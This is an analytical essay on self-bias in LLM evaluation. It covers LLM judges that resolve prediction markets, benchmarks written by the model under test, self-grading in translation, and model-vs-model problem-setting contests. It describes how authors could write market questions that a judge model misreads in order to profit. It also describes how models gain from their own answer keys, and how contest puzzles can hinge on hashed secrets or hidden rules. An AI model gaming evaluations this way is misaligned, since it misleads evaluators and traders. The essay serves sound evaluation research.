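Suppose a contract is on whether a company will sell an asset by Sunday, and everyone puts the chance at 50%. The author's tests show that the judge answers NO if the sale happens on time but the company announces it after the deadline. If a fifth of on-time sales are announced late, the judge will answer YES only 40% of the time. The author can then buy NO shares for 50 cents that are worth 60 cents on average, without lying or giving anyone grounds to accuse the judge of bias.

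An author may find such a question quickly. If a judge misreads one question in six, roughly the error rate in Kota's test, an author who tries ten unrelated drafts has an 84% chance of finding at least one that works. This is an overestimate, since many of the errors came from missing search results, which an author can't fully predict. But an author can easily predict that a judge will tend to answer NO when it finds little evidence. The author could choose an event that few outlets report, name an obscure source and buy NO.

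Traders can run the same tests, because the model and prompt are public. Buyers on Augur could not test how token holders would rule. One well-funded trader who spots the problem can correct the price for everyone. But on a platform with thousands of small markets, many questions might never attract such a trader, while each author needs to test only its own questions.

Caliber Ratings' *For AI Agents* gives agents instructions for writing markets that a language model will resolve. It tells them to ask "Who won the 2024 NBA Finals?" rather than "Did the Celtics win?", list every plausible answer, and provide four or five public sources. These rules make the model less likely to resolve a market incorrectly, whichever side the author has bet on.

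A platform could make rehearsal harder by publishing a list of approved judges and picking one at random after the author submits the question. The author would then need wording that most of the judges misread in the same way, and the overlap in Kota's results suggests that such wording exists. Random selection would also reduce the certainty that Hall's proposal is meant to give traders.

Chainlink's *Aletheia* describes a prototype in which several models check each question before the market opens. This should catch careless drafting, but models that interpret a question the same way the judge does may not flag that people would read it differently.

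Kota suggests letting the models resolve a question only when they all agree with high confidence, and sending the rest to people. In the test, this would have left 12 wrong answers among 563. Requiring only agreement would have left 114 wrong among 978. However, nobody wrote those questions to fool the models, and an author who had bet on the outcome would look for cases where the models agree on the wrong answer.

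Hall also wants platforms to develop standard combinations of model and prompt. That would stop question writers from choosing a judge that suits them, but they could still test their questions on the standard judge beforehand.

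## Benchmarks written by the model they test

FutureSearch's researchers did not measure whether their top-ranked model had benefited from resolving most of the questions. Researchers have measured a similar advantage on other benchmarks, where many models do unusually well on tests they wrote themselves, even though nobody has rewarded them for writing questions that suit them.

### How a model writes a benchmark

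A company that wants to compare models on a narrow task may find that no benchmark covers it, and paying experts to write one is slow. Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory*, describe a method called BenchMaker, which starts from nothing more than a description of the task:

1. The model lists attributes that a question could have, such as its topic or the number of reasoning steps, with several possible values for each.
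2. Given a random combination of these values, the model writes a question, a worked solution, a set of options and the correct answer. It checks each part as it goes.
3. The model answers the question several more times. If its most common answer differs from the one in the key, it compares the two solutions and chooses between them.
4. The share of its attempts that disagree with the key serves as a difficulty rating. The hardest questions go back into the prompt as examples to surpass.

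Each BenchMaker question costs about half a cent. Twelve models' scores on these questions had a correlation of 0.967 (1 would be a perfect match) with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a human-written test of knowledge and reasoning. This high correlation can still hide an advantage for the model that wrote the questions, because one model in twelve can gain a few points without changing the correlation much. The same model also does all the checking, so its consistent mistakes end up in the answer key.

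Tasks such as translation have no single correct answer. There, the model that wrote the test often grades the results too.

### Measuring the advantage

A high score on one's own test may only mean that the test is easy. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, a later paper by much of the same team, therefore divide a model's score by the average score of a set of reference models on the same test. Self-bias is the difference between this relative score on the model's own benchmark and on a human-written one:

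*B* = *s*ₒ/*m*ₒ − *s*ₕ/*m*ₕ

Here *s* is the model's score, *m* is the reference models' average, and the subscripts stand for the model's own benchmark (o) and the human one (h). The following scores for three models are invented:

| Model | Human-written test | Relative score | Test written by A | Relative score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.857 | 57% | 0.950 | +0.093 |
| B | 70% | 1.000 | 56% | 0.933 | −0.067 |
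| C | 80% | 1.143 | 67% | 1.117 | −0.026 |

A's test is harder than the human one, so even A's score falls. But B's and C's scores fall much further, and A overtakes B, with a self-bias of 0.093. Because the three models are also the reference set, A's relative gain equals the combined relative losses of B and C.

The formula treats the human benchmark as fair, which it may not be. If a model saw the human-written questions in training, its score on them is too high and its self-bias looks smaller than it is. Some models in the *SILENCER* experiments did relatively worse on most or all of the model-written tests. A statistical check found signs of contamination in broadly the same models, two of the seven for mathematics and four for language understanding. A lower score on a model-written benchmark is therefore weak evidence against self-bias. Contamination also exaggerates the self-bias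 of models that had not seen the human questions, because they look worse on those questions by comparison.

### Wording, choice of questions and answer keys

The seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, each used BenchMaker to write tests of mathematics and language understanding. Their self-bias averaged 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. If the reference models average 60%, this equals about 6 percentage points in mathematics and 3.5 in language understanding.

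To find the source, Yuan and colleagues let each model supply only one part of a benchmark. In one comparison, the model reworded human questions, and in another, it wrote the answer key for them. In a third, it wrote the questions, and OpenAI's o3-mini reworded and answered them in place of human annotators.

| What the model supplied | Self-bias, mathematics | Self-bias, language understanding |
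|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.103 | 0.058 |
| Wording | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Choice of questions | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Answer key | 0.092 | 0.055 |

The parts add up to more than the whole, so they overlap, but the answer key matters far more than the rest. o3-mini marked about 12% of the answers in the models' mathematics keys as wrong. If the model that wrote a question repeats its mistake on the test, it is scored as correct, and a model that solves the problem correctly is scored as wrong.

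The paper includes a short proof that writing the answer key helps models on average. Suppose model *i* gives answer *y* to a question with probability *p*ᵢ(*y*). If it wrote the key, its answer matches with probability Σ*p*ᵢ(*y*)², summed over the possible answers. If model *j* wrote the key, the probability is Σ*p*ᵢ(*y*)*p*ⱼ(*y*). For example, if one model answers "12" 80% of the time and "15" otherwise, and another does the reverse, each matches its own key 68% of the time and the other's 32% of the time, whichever answer is right.

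Averaged over a group of models, answers match the model's own key at least as often as they match keys drawn from the whole group. But an individual model can match its own key less often than another model's. For example, a model that answers "12" 60% of the time and "15" otherwise matches its own key 52% of the time, but it would match 60% of the time if the key came from a model that always answers "12".

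### Mixing authors

The researchers then tried to remove the bias. They had the models pool their lists of topics, reword one another's questions, and revise their answer keys after seeing the other models' answers. They also combined questions from several authors into one benchmark. These are the results for mathematics, with a larger set of reference models than before:

| Version of the benchmark | Self-bias | Correlation with the human benchmark |
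|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.121 | 0.79 |
| Pooled topics | 0.118 | 0.79 |
| Questions reworded by other models | 0.107 | 0.80 |
| Revised answer keys | 0.111 | 0.83 |
| All three changes | 0.100 | 0.84 |
| All three, with questions from several authors | 0.022 | 0.92 |
| The same, with some authors weighted more | 0.014 | 0.94 |

The first three changes together removed only about a sixth of the bias. Revising the keys raised the share of correct answers only from 87.7% to 89.2%, probably because each author still had the final say on its own key.

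Most of the reduction in self-bias came from combining questions by different authors, and dilution explains most of that effect. If a model has a self-bias of 0.1 on its own questions, its overall self-bias should be about 0.033 when it wrote a third of the questions and about 0.014 when it wrote a seventh. The measured values were 0.031 with three authors and 0.008 with seven. Taking more questions from the same authors didn't help unless the researchers also weighted the authors, and even then it helped only slightly.

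The weighting favours authors whose tests rank the models in much the same order as the combined benchmark. This works as long as the authors make different mistakes. If most of them share a mistake, as the models in Kota's test of market resolvers often did, the weighting could favour the authors who make it.

### Writing the texts and judging the translations

A program can mark multiple-choice questions, but in translation a model's preferences can affect the marks as well. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025), a study from Google and ETH Zurich, tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 on translation into English from Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo. Each model wrote 200 texts per language on assigned topics and in assigned styles, and all three translated them.

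The researchers compared three arrangements. In the first, models wrote the texts and a separate scoring program, MetricX-QE, rated the translations. In the second, the texts came from a human-written collection and the models graded the translations from 1 to 6. In the third, the same model wrote the texts and graded the translations. The researchers converted all scores to ranks, with 1 as the best. These are the average ranks when one model did both jobs:

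| Translations by | Gemini's benchmark | GPT's benchmark | Claude's benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.22 | 1.51 | 1.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.53 | 1.22 | 1.51 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.56 | 1.78 | 1.12 |

Each model came first on its own benchmark. Without these self-assessments, the remaining results all fit the order Gemini, GPT, Claude.

Xu and colleagues define self-bias as the rank a model gives itself minus the average rank the other two models give it, so a negative number means the model favours itself. For Claude this is 1.12 − (1.56 + 1.78)/2, or −0.55. The measure needs no human benchmark, but it relies on the other two models ranking the third fairly.

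| Model | Wrote the texts only | Judged the translations only | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.12 | −0.30 | −0.26 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.24 | −0.44 | −0.29 |
| Claude Opus 4 | −0.09 | −0.30 | −0.55 |

The paper concludes that the two biases compound, but the evidence that writing the texts adds to a judging model's bias is strong only for Claude. Claude's bias when it did both exceeded the sum of its biases from writing alone and judging alone. Gemini and GPT showed more bias when they did both than when they only wrote the texts, but less than when they only judged. The comparison with judging alone is rough because that test used different texts.

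### Why a model's own text suits it

Xu and colleagues' proposed explanation is that each model writes in a recognisable way, translates that kind of text more accurately, and rates it higher when judging. They measured how many short sequences of letters the texts shared. Gemini's Bemba texts were more similar to its own texts on other topics than to the other models' texts, and the same was true of GPT and Claude.

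The models wrote less varied text than people did in Bemba and Aymara, which they know less well than English. About 22% of Gemini's texts and 6% of GPT's got stuck repeating a phrase. In one Aymara text about mobile phones, Gemini repeated the same word dozens of times, then translated the passage into an ordinary English sentence. This gave it only a small advantage, since it kept the repetition in 90% of its translations of its own faulty Aymara texts, compared with 94% for GPT and Claude. None of Claude's texts had the fault, yet Claude had the largest bias when it did both jobs, so repetition can't be the main explanation for the bias.

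A model may also avoid writing text it can't translate. When the researchers asked for a text and a reference translation together, the texts were easier to translate than when they asked for the text alone. For Gemini's Bemba texts, asking for both lowered the error score from 8.5 to 2.7. However, self-bias remained when the models wrote only the texts.

Other studies support the idea that familiarity matters. In *InfiniteScienceGym* (2026), a benchmark of scientific data analysis, models generally scored higher on questions they had reworded themselves, perhaps because they could better resolve the ambiguities they had introduced. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) measured how predictable judges found answers, using the probability they gave each word fragment. This averaged about a half for answers from the judge's own model family and about a quarter for other answers. Allowing for this difference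 reduced the judges' preference for their own family by 61%, so familiarity seems to explain much, but not all, of that preference.

All of these effects can occur without the model trying to win, because even a model that tries to be fair will write in its own style and repeat its own mistakes. The translation prompt asked for a coherent text suitable for translation, and didn't say that the model writing it would later translate it or grade the results. In a further experiment with open-ended chatbot questions, the prompt did say that the questions would be used to compare models, but it instructed the model to avoid questions too specific to any one model.

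### How far varied texts help

If sameness causes the bias, more varied texts should reduce it. Xu and colleagues took three subsets from each set of 200 Bemba or Aymara texts: the 50 most alike, the 50 most varied and 50 at random. When the separate program did the scoring, the bias for Gemini and GPT was about a third smaller with the most varied texts than with the most alike. For Claude, it went from −0.21 to slightly above zero. Claude's improvement was the largest of the three according to the paper's own figures, although the paper describes it as the most modest.

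Variety helped less when the models that wrote the texts also judged. Gemini's bias shrank from −0.40 to −0.25 and Claude's from −0.69 to −0.60, while GPT's barely changed. An unfiltered set of texts would be close to the random set, and compared with that set, filtering for variety improved Claude's bias only from −0.62 to −0.60. Filtering for variety is therefore mainly useful when someone other than the author judges.

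Language made a bigger difference. When the models wrote in English and translated into Bemba or Aymara, no bias exceeded 0.15 in either direction. In the chatbot experiment, Gemini and Claude showed almost no self-bias in English or Korean, but GPT favoured itself by about 0.2 in both, nearly as much as in Bemba.

### Results from 2026

Newer models still favour their own family when they judge. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that judges ranked their own family's answers 1.27 places higher than other judges did.

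There is less evidence that newer models benefit from writing the questions when a program checks the answers. This fits the *SILENCER* results, in which the answer key caused most of the bias. In *DevBench*, Kumarappan, Golnari and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 each write about 600 programming tasks, which human reviewers screened. Nine newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, then attempted the tasks, and hidden tests checked their code. After adjusting for the difficulty of each model's tasks, the researchers found that the newer models had no significant advantage on tasks written by a model from their own family, but they did not test any model on tasks it had written.

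In *SemVerBench*, Chen and Liu (2026) asked Claude, GPT and Gemini models to write hard questions about whether a given version of a program satisfies a stated requirement. They discarded the models' suggested answers and used software to find the correct ones. GPT-4.1 scored 84% on questions written by its own model family and 74% on those from the other two, a gap that could be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 70% on its own family's questions and 84% on the others', which was the only significant difference.

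The comparison doesn't account for question difficulty, which could explain why this result seems to contradict self-bias. If Gemini's questions were harder for every model, Gemini would score worse on its own questions than on the others, and the Claude and GPT models would score better on their own because the questions used for comparison include Gemini's. All six models fit that pattern, so the data could be consistent with no self-bias, or with a small bias hidden by the difficulty of Gemini's questions.

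The way a benchmark selects its questions can also put the model that wrote them at a disadvantage. *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (Yoa, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one AI agent writes a problem, a second checks it, and a third tries to solve it. If the third succeeds, the first writes a harder version. The system keeps a problem once the third agent fails to solve it. When the same model plays all three roles, the benchmark fills up with problems that model got wrong.

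*M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual language benchmark, shows how large this effect can be. Its grammar questions had to fool at least two of five models from different companies. The researchers then scored each company's models on only the questions that would have qualified without that company's model. Meta's models gained 0.12 and those of DeepSeek and xAI gained 0.07, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The effect also appeared in models from the same companies that had not been used to select questions.

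### When the ranking changes

On a benchmark with several authors, a model's overall gain is the share of questions its family wrote multiplied by its extra score on those questions. The gain changes the ranking if it is larger than the gap to a rival that has no similar gain.

*DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev et al., 2026) tested 24 models on 750 tasks, written by several model families, that required online tools such as databases and web services. Among the 17 models whose family wrote some of the tasks, the average advantage on their own family's tasks was only half a percentage point. But GLM-5.1 solved 71.9% of its family's tasks and 46.4% of the rest. The overall scores imply that its family wrote about 15% of the tasks, so the difference added 3.9 points to its total. GLM-5.1 led the next model by only 1.8 points, and fell from second place to third when the researchers removed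 its family's tasks. The rest of the ranking hardly changed.

GLM's tasks may have been easier for everyone, since these figures aren't adjusted for difficulty either. The method could also favour models from the same family as a task's author. A task entered the benchmark only after an agent had completed it, and the system replayed the results that agent had received. A model that tried a genuinely different route got an error message, and models from the author's family may be more likely to take the recorded route. However, MiniMax-M3 and Claude Haiku 4.5 did almost 20 points worse on their own families' tasks, though judging by their scores, each family wrote only about 25 to 30 tasks.

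When one model writes the whole benchmark, nothing dilutes its self-bias. A bias the size of the mathematics average in *SILENCER* could reverse the order of two models about 6 points apart, or further apart if the rival's score also falls. The leading models are often closer than that. When Gemini, GPT and Claude ranked three weaker open models in the translation study, all three gave the same order, because the differences in quality were much larger than the bias. A model-written benchmark can therefore separate strong models from weak ones but still be unreliable for ranking the strongest.

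Bias in judging doesn't always change a ranking. In *CSWBench* (2026), a creative-writing benchmark, GPT-5.6-Sol judged its own texts and those of other models. After an adjustment based on human ratings, its marks were higher for its own texts and those of two other GPT models than for texts from other model families. Leaving out its marks for GPT models didn't change the ranking.

Developers can also limit what the model writing the questions decides. *SOMA* (2026), a benchmark on understanding video, used Gemini 2.5 Flash to write its questions and also tested it on them. Gemini only filled in fixed templates, and both the right and wrong answers came from existing descriptions of the videos. This prevents Gemini from writing its own mistakes into the answer key, but it doesn't correct errors in the descriptions. Open-ended work such as translation or fiction has no such answer key, so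 developers need people or models from other families to judge it.

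## Contests in which models set problems for each other

In 1535 Antonio Maria Fior challenged the Venetian mathematician Niccolò Tartaglia to a duel. Each man deposited thirty problems with a notary, and whoever solved more of the other's within fifty days would win. Tartaglia soon solved all of Fior's problems, while Fior solved none of Tartaglia's. Henniger and Poesia (2026) add in *The Token Games* that the victory showed that Tartaglia had a general method for solving cubic equations before anyone had published one.

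Language models now compete in similar duels, in which a model scores points when its rivals fail on problems it wrote. Self-bias can appear even without such a reward. Rivals may fail because a problem is hard but fair, or because it has a wrong answer key or an undisclosed rule, or is built around a secret.

### Rating authors and solvers together

In *MathDuels* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026), 19 models each wrote 30 problems, five in each of six areas such as algebra and probability. Some of the 19 were the same model at a higher and a lower reasoning-effort setting. Each model first wrote itself a prompt for a hard problem, then wrote the problem and its answer, then rewrote the problem to make it harder. When the four models that were best at writing problems did so in a single step, solvers got 5.1% of the answers wrong, compared with 25.0% after all three steps.

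The other 18 models attempted each problem, and a program compared their answers with the author's. The researchers excluded 11 of the 570 problems as invalid, which left 10,062 attempts.

Simply counting correct answers would be unfair, because no model attempts its own problems, so the author of the hardest set gets an easier test than everyone else. The researchers therefore used the Rasch model, a standard method in the statistics of exams. It gives each solver an ability *s* and each problem a difficulty *d* on the same scale:

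P(correct) = σ(*s* − *d*) = 1/(1 + e^−(*s* − *d*))

A solver has an even chance of solving a problem when its ability equals the problem's difficulty. A program finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the attempts, and the researchers convert them into chess-style ratings, with one unit of ability or difficulty equal to about 174 points. For a problem rated 2,000, GPT-5.4, with a solver rating of 2,268, is 268 points or 1.54 units above the problem's difficulty, so its chance of success is 1/(1 + e^−1.54), or 82%. Grok 4.1 Fast, rated 1,500, is 2.88 units below the problem's difficulty and has a 5% chance.

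A model's rating as an author is the average difficulty of its problems, and its overall rating is the average of its two ratings. These are four of the results:

| Model | As solver | As author | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2,214 | 1,624 | 1,919 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2,268 | 1,473 | 1,870 |
| Grok 4.20 | 1,950 | 1,020 | 1,485 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, low effort | 1,264 | 1,226 | 1,245 |

GPT-5.4 was the best solver, but Gemini 3.1 Pro came first overall because it wrote the hardest problems. The margins of error for the two models overlap, so their order could be due to chance. Solving problems and writing them are partly separate skills. Grok 4.20 was the seventh-best solver and the worst author, while Gemini 3 Flash at low effort was the worst solver and the eighth-best author. But the three best solvers were also the three best authors.

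Most models had difficulty writing hard problems. About 39% of the valid problems did not distinguish between the contestants because every solver answered them correctly.

### Three guards and a checker that also competes

A wrong answer key could make an easy problem look very hard. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote a sound problem about how much a certain mathematical operation can stretch a function, but gave the wrong answer. Of the 17 models that Xu and colleagues counted for this problem, 15 found the right answer, 1/π, but all 15 would have failed under DeepSeek's key.

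MathDuels has three guards against undeserved credit:

- A model gets no credit for solving its own problems.
- If any solver disagrees with the author's answer, another model acts as verifier. It reads the problem, the proposed answers and the solvers' reasoning. It excludes the problem if there is no single well-defined answer, and otherwise picks the correct answer, which replaces the author's.
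- If the author's own answer was wrong, the problem counts towards its rating for no more than the average difficulty of the problems it answered correctly.

Together these measures remove most of the gain from a bad problem, but they don't penalise the author for writing one. Suppose an author can write either safe problems with a difficulty of 1,200 or risky ones with a difficulty of 1,800, half of which the verifier will exclude. If it writes 30 risky problems, about 15 remain and its rating is 1,800. The verifier excluded under 2% of the problems in the actual contest, so the models don't seem to have exploited this.

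GPT-5.4 was both the verifier and a competitor. A biased verifier could keep its own faulty problems, exclude its rivals' hard ones or prefer its own answers. Xu and colleagues tested their choice of verifier by having Gemini 3.1 Pro check 414 problems again. The two models agreed on whether to keep a problem 97.5% of the time. When both kept a problem, they picked the same answer 99.4% of the time. The researchers worked through the two problems where the answers differed by hand and found that each model had been wrong once. Taking the most common answer from three attempts corrected both errors.

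The agreement on answers is good evidence that GPT-5.4 did not favour its own. The agreement on exclusions is weaker evidence, because two verifiers that keep almost every problem will usually agree even if they exclude different ones. They disagreed on 2.5% of problems, which is about ten, nearly as many as GPT-5.4 excluded in the whole contest. Gemini was GPT-5.4's closest rival, so it was not a neutral checker either.

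A few wrong exclusions would probably not have changed the results much. Removing one problem that is 600 points harder than a model's average problem lowers that model's author rating by about 20 points and its overall rating by 10, while the gap between first and second place was 49. The researchers could still have avoided the question by choosing a verifier that was not competing.

### Questions that suit their author

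MathDuels doesn't count a model's attempts at its own problems. *SKATE, a Scalable Tournament Eval* (Gould, Mlodozeniec and Brown, 2025) counts them, which let the researchers measure whether models write questions that favour themselves. Over 50 rounds, six models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, wrote short Python programs and asked what each program would print. Running the program gave the correct answer, so no model could supply a false one.

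The model that wrote a question also wrote nine wrong options. Each model answered the question many times, choosing between the right answer and three of the wrong ones in random order, until the researchers had a stable estimate of its chance of being correct. In the prompt, the researchers offered models a point for each valid question they wrote and a point for each question they answered correctly, including their own. They asked for puzzles that opponents would find as hard as possible but that the model writing them could answer at least 55% of the time. The rules also excluded questions too similar to a model's earlier ones, so it couldn't keep repeating one successful trick.

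The researchers then looked only at questions that the model that wrote them had answered correctly more than 55% of the time. On these, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Haiku 3 and Claude Sonnet 4 each did best, relative to the other players, on the questions they had written. Claude Sonnet 3.5 came close. Claude Haiku 3.5 had written no questions that passed the filter.

The filter produces some of this advantage by itself. Suppose two equally good models each answer half of a random set of questions correctly, and their successes are unrelated. Keeping only the questions the first model gets right gives it a score of 100% and the other 50%, even though neither wrote questions to suit itself. To test whether the writing matters, the researchers could apply the same filter to other authors' questions, keeping only those GPT-4o can answer. If its lead on these were smaller than on its own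 questions, its writing would explain the difference.

The result does show what an author can gain by selecting questions. Gould and colleagues compare the filter to a system that checks whether it can answer a question before asking it. Such a system could choose questions that suit it without identifying why they do.

Sonnet 3.5 and Sonnet 4 adjusted during the game, writing questions that their rivals found progressively harder. But giving the question writers more information about earlier questions and rivals' scores made little difference to the final ranking, so the models were not yet good at using it.

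### Questions aimed at a rival's weak points

Newer models use what they learn about a rival. In *LivingArena*, Chen, Tu and colleagues (2026) ran a 3,600-round tournament between ten models and showed each question writer how its opponent had answered its earlier questions. In the regular rounds, the question writer stayed with the same subject 20.2% of the time after its opponent failed a question, compared with 4.0% after a correct answer.

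The failures often revealed a lasting weakness. The researchers used the first two of four games to find subjects in which a model had failed, then checked how it did on new questions in the other two. When the same model wrote the new questions, the answering model got 31.4% wrong in subjects it had failed before and 7.1% wrong in other subjects. When different models wrote them, the rates were 18.3% and 3.6%. A question aimed at a rival can therefore be a fair test of something the rival does badly.

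Targeting can still distort a ranking if the model writing the questions finds one weak point and keeps returning to it. LivingArena limits this by reducing the points for repeated successes in the same subject during the first eight of each match's ten rounds. The first two successes earn a full point each, the third earns half a point, and later ones earn a fifth of a point. The choice of subject seems to have had little effect on the overall ranking. When the researchers assigned the subjects and weighted all six equally, no model moved by more than one place.

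The researchers told authors in the prompt to look for weaknesses. When they removed that instruction and the running score, authors returned to a subject after a failure 35.6% of the time, up from 24.7%. The original rate was probably lower because the prompt had also included an instruction to explore new subjects. The researchers told the answering models to sound confident even when guessing, so that the author couldn't spot their weak points. This makes sense in a contest, but people who use such a model would want to know when it is unsure.

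In LivingArena, a model that writes a question must also submit its answer and a way to verify it. Three judge models that aren't competing check the submission before the opponent sees the question, and a single objection is enough to reject it. The author loses a point for each rejection. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 91.3% of valid questions correctly, but the judges rejected 30.0% of the questions it wrote. Some rejected questions had calculations that contradicted the stated answer. In other cases, the author noticed a flaw while verifying its answer and corrected the reasoning but not the question.

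Requiring all three judges to agree excludes more bad questions, but also more good ones. If each judge independently rejected 5% of good questions, the panel would reject about 14% of them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the judges may make the same mistakes, and have not yet had experts check the judges' decisions across subjects.

### Games that come with a hint

*Environment Duels* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used small text games instead of questions. Nine models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each wrote ten games, such as one in which the player must find a fault in a cooling system with an unreliable temperature probe. Each model also wrote a hint for each game, and tried to make games that capable players would lose without the hint but win with it.

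All nine models played four versions of each game, with and without the hint. Each author then saw how the others had played and could revise each game once before everyone played again, for a total of 12,960 attempts. The researchers scored authors on difficulty, which is how often players failed without the hint, and on hint lift, which is how much the hint raised players' success rate.

The revisions made the games harder. The average solve rate without the hint fell from 84.9% to 78.5%, while the rate with the hint stayed at about 91%, so the gain from the hint rose from 6.3 to 13.4 percentage points. Players with the hint would also have done worse if authors had simply made their games impossible. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were the best solvers, but three smaller models wrote the hardest games. In MathDuels, too, the best solvers were not the best authors.

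Hint lift gives an author no credit for a game that nobody can win, because players fail with or without the hint, but the difficulty score gives such a game full marks. The researchers therefore audited every version that all nine models had lost in either condition, which was three of the 360. All three were invalid according to Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and a manual review, and the researchers excluded them.

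Three games had a high hint lift even though they were broken. In one, by Qwen3.8-27B, players had to plan deliveries around deadlines that they could see only after delivering. Nobody won without the hint, and eight of nine won with it. The other two were versions of a game by Gemini 3.8 Flash whose stated rule for temperature didn't match its code. Nobody won these without the hint either, and four of nine won with it. There is no evidence that the authors planned this, but an author could deliberately produce a high hint lift by leaving a rule out of the game and putting it in the hint.

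The instructions forbade "unknowable secrets", bugs and rules aimed at particular opponents, and each model reviewed the games it had written in a fresh session. The audit was narrower than the instructions, because a game with a hidden rule could pass it after a single lucky win without the hint.

Jin and colleagues also count each model's attempts at its own games in its scores. A player sees only the game's text, so it can't look up the solution, but it may reason in the same way as the author. These games make up a ninth of a model's solve rate. If a model won its own games 18 percentage points more often than it otherwise would, its solve rate would rise by two points. Its difficulty score would fall by the same amount, because its own wins count there too. Qwen3.8-27B gained 10 points from its own hints and 17.5 from GPT-5.6 Sol's, which suggests that familiarity was not a large advantage.

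### Puzzles that only their author can solve

In The Token Games, each puzzle is a short program that tests whether an input satisfies certain conditions, and the solver has to find an input that passes. The model that wrote the puzzle must also supply a solution. If the writer's solution fails the test, the solver gets the point. If the writer's solution passes and the solver's fails, the writer gets the point. If both pass, nobody scores.

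Eighteen models played 918 duels of 14 rounds each. The models' solutions to their own puzzles failed 28.2% of the time. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, asked for a number whose fifth power leaves a remainder of 754,241 when divided by 1,022,117, but its own answer, 123,456, was wrong. Grok 4.20 wrote a puzzle that no input could satisfy because it required dividing by zero, which is an error in Python. Rivals solved another 55.6% of the puzzles, so the model that wrote the puzzle won only about 16% of the time.

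Running the author's solution proves that a puzzle has a solution, but not that anyone else could find it. For example, a hash function turns an input into a scrambled value that is easy to compute and, if well designed, practically impossible to reverse. An author can choose a secret number, compute its hash and ask the rival to find the number. Tartaglia also set problems that his opponent couldn't solve, but he had discovered a method that others could have discovered too, whereas the author of a hash puzzle only has to pick a number and hash it.

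GPT-5.4 used hashing in 48.3% of its puzzles, and GPT-5.5 used cryptography in 50.7% of its puzzles. These two models were also the most successful puzzle writers, winning 60.4% and 38.2% of their rounds respectively. The puzzles may still have been solvable, since a model can write a weak hash function that a good solver can reverse.

Henniger and Poesia had each model try its own puzzles again without its notes. Either the model that wrote the puzzle or its rival solved 95.0% of all valid puzzles, but only 85.2% of those written by GPT-5.4. Rivals had failed on 431 of GPT-5.4's puzzles, and the published counts imply that GPT-5.4 solved 332 of these again and failed on 99. The researchers consider such failures consistent with real difficulty, but a model that built a puzzle from a secret answer would fail in the same way.

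A contest could make this check a rule by giving credit only for puzzles that the author can solve again in a fresh session. On the same counts, GPT-5.4 would have won 46.5% of its rounds as an author instead of 60.4%, and GPT-5.5 would have won 35.6%, so GPT-5.4 would still have led. A model that tends to choose the same secret numbers could still get credit for a puzzle it can't solve, by guessing its own answer.

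### What a bad problem gains its author

The table shows what an author could gain under each contest's rules.

| Contest | Broken problem | Obscure problem | Problem that only its author can solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathDuels | Nothing if the verifier excludes it, but no penalty | Credit if solvers fail | Credit if the verifier accepts the author's answer |
| SKATE | Cannot enter, because the program must run | An advantage only if the author can predict the output | An advantage, if the author can predict the output |
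| LivingArena | Loses a point if any judge objects | A point if the rival fails | A point, if all the judges can verify the answer |
| Environment Duels | A higher difficulty score unless the audit removes it | A higher difficulty score | Higher difficulty and hint lift if the hint reveals a hidden rule |
| The Token Games | The rival gets a point if the author's solution fails | A point if the rival fails | A point |

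An author's choice between an easy problem and a risky one also depends on what the easy one would earn. In MathDuels, an easy problem lowers the author's average but an excluded one doesn't, so the author does better with an excluded problem than an easy one. In LivingArena, the author loses a point if its question is rejected, and the rival gains a point if it answers correctly. Either change moves the match score one point in the rival's favor, so a broken question hurts the author's chance of winning no more than an easy one, although the judges' penalty also lowers the author's separate score as a question writer.

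The Token Games is stricter, because an easy puzzle gives neither model an advantage and a puzzle whose author's own solution fails gives the rival a point. GPT-5.5 at low reasoning effort solved 89.3% of its rivals' valid puzzles, the fifth-best result, but finished fourteenth. Its own solutions failed on 66.4% of the puzzles it wrote.

None of the five contests specifically bans obscure subjects, but choosing one may not help a problem's author much. In MathDuels, GPT-5.2 wrote an advanced topology problem that 17 of 19 models solved. Only 11 solved its problem about colouring the corners of a twelve-sided figure, which takes no specialist knowledge to understand. Xu and colleagues suggest that technical problems often become routine once a solver recognises the standard method, while a short puzzle may not indicate which method to use.

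People who write questions for models sometimes have to follow stricter rules. Contributors to *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), a set of mathematics questions meant to be hard for current models, were told that a question's complexity should not come only from computation. They also could not submit questions that models fail only because they misread a symbol, or questions whose solutions depend on work the public can't access. The last rule would exclude a problem based on an unpublished method like Tartaglia's, and the rule on computation would probably exclude many hash puzzles.

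Someone has to judge whether a question meets such rules, but much of the appeal of these contests is that they need no experts. The whole Token Games tournament cost about $2,400. Its organisers could limit the added work by sending experts only the 5% of valid puzzles, roughly 460, that neither the rival nor the author could solve afterwards.

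## Training on problems the model sets itself

In self-play training, rewards change the model, whereas winning a contest with a bad problem only earns it points. One role, the proposer, writes tasks, and another, the solver, attempts them. A training algorithm updates both. If a type of bad task earns the proposer a high reward, the algorithm makes it write more tasks of that type.

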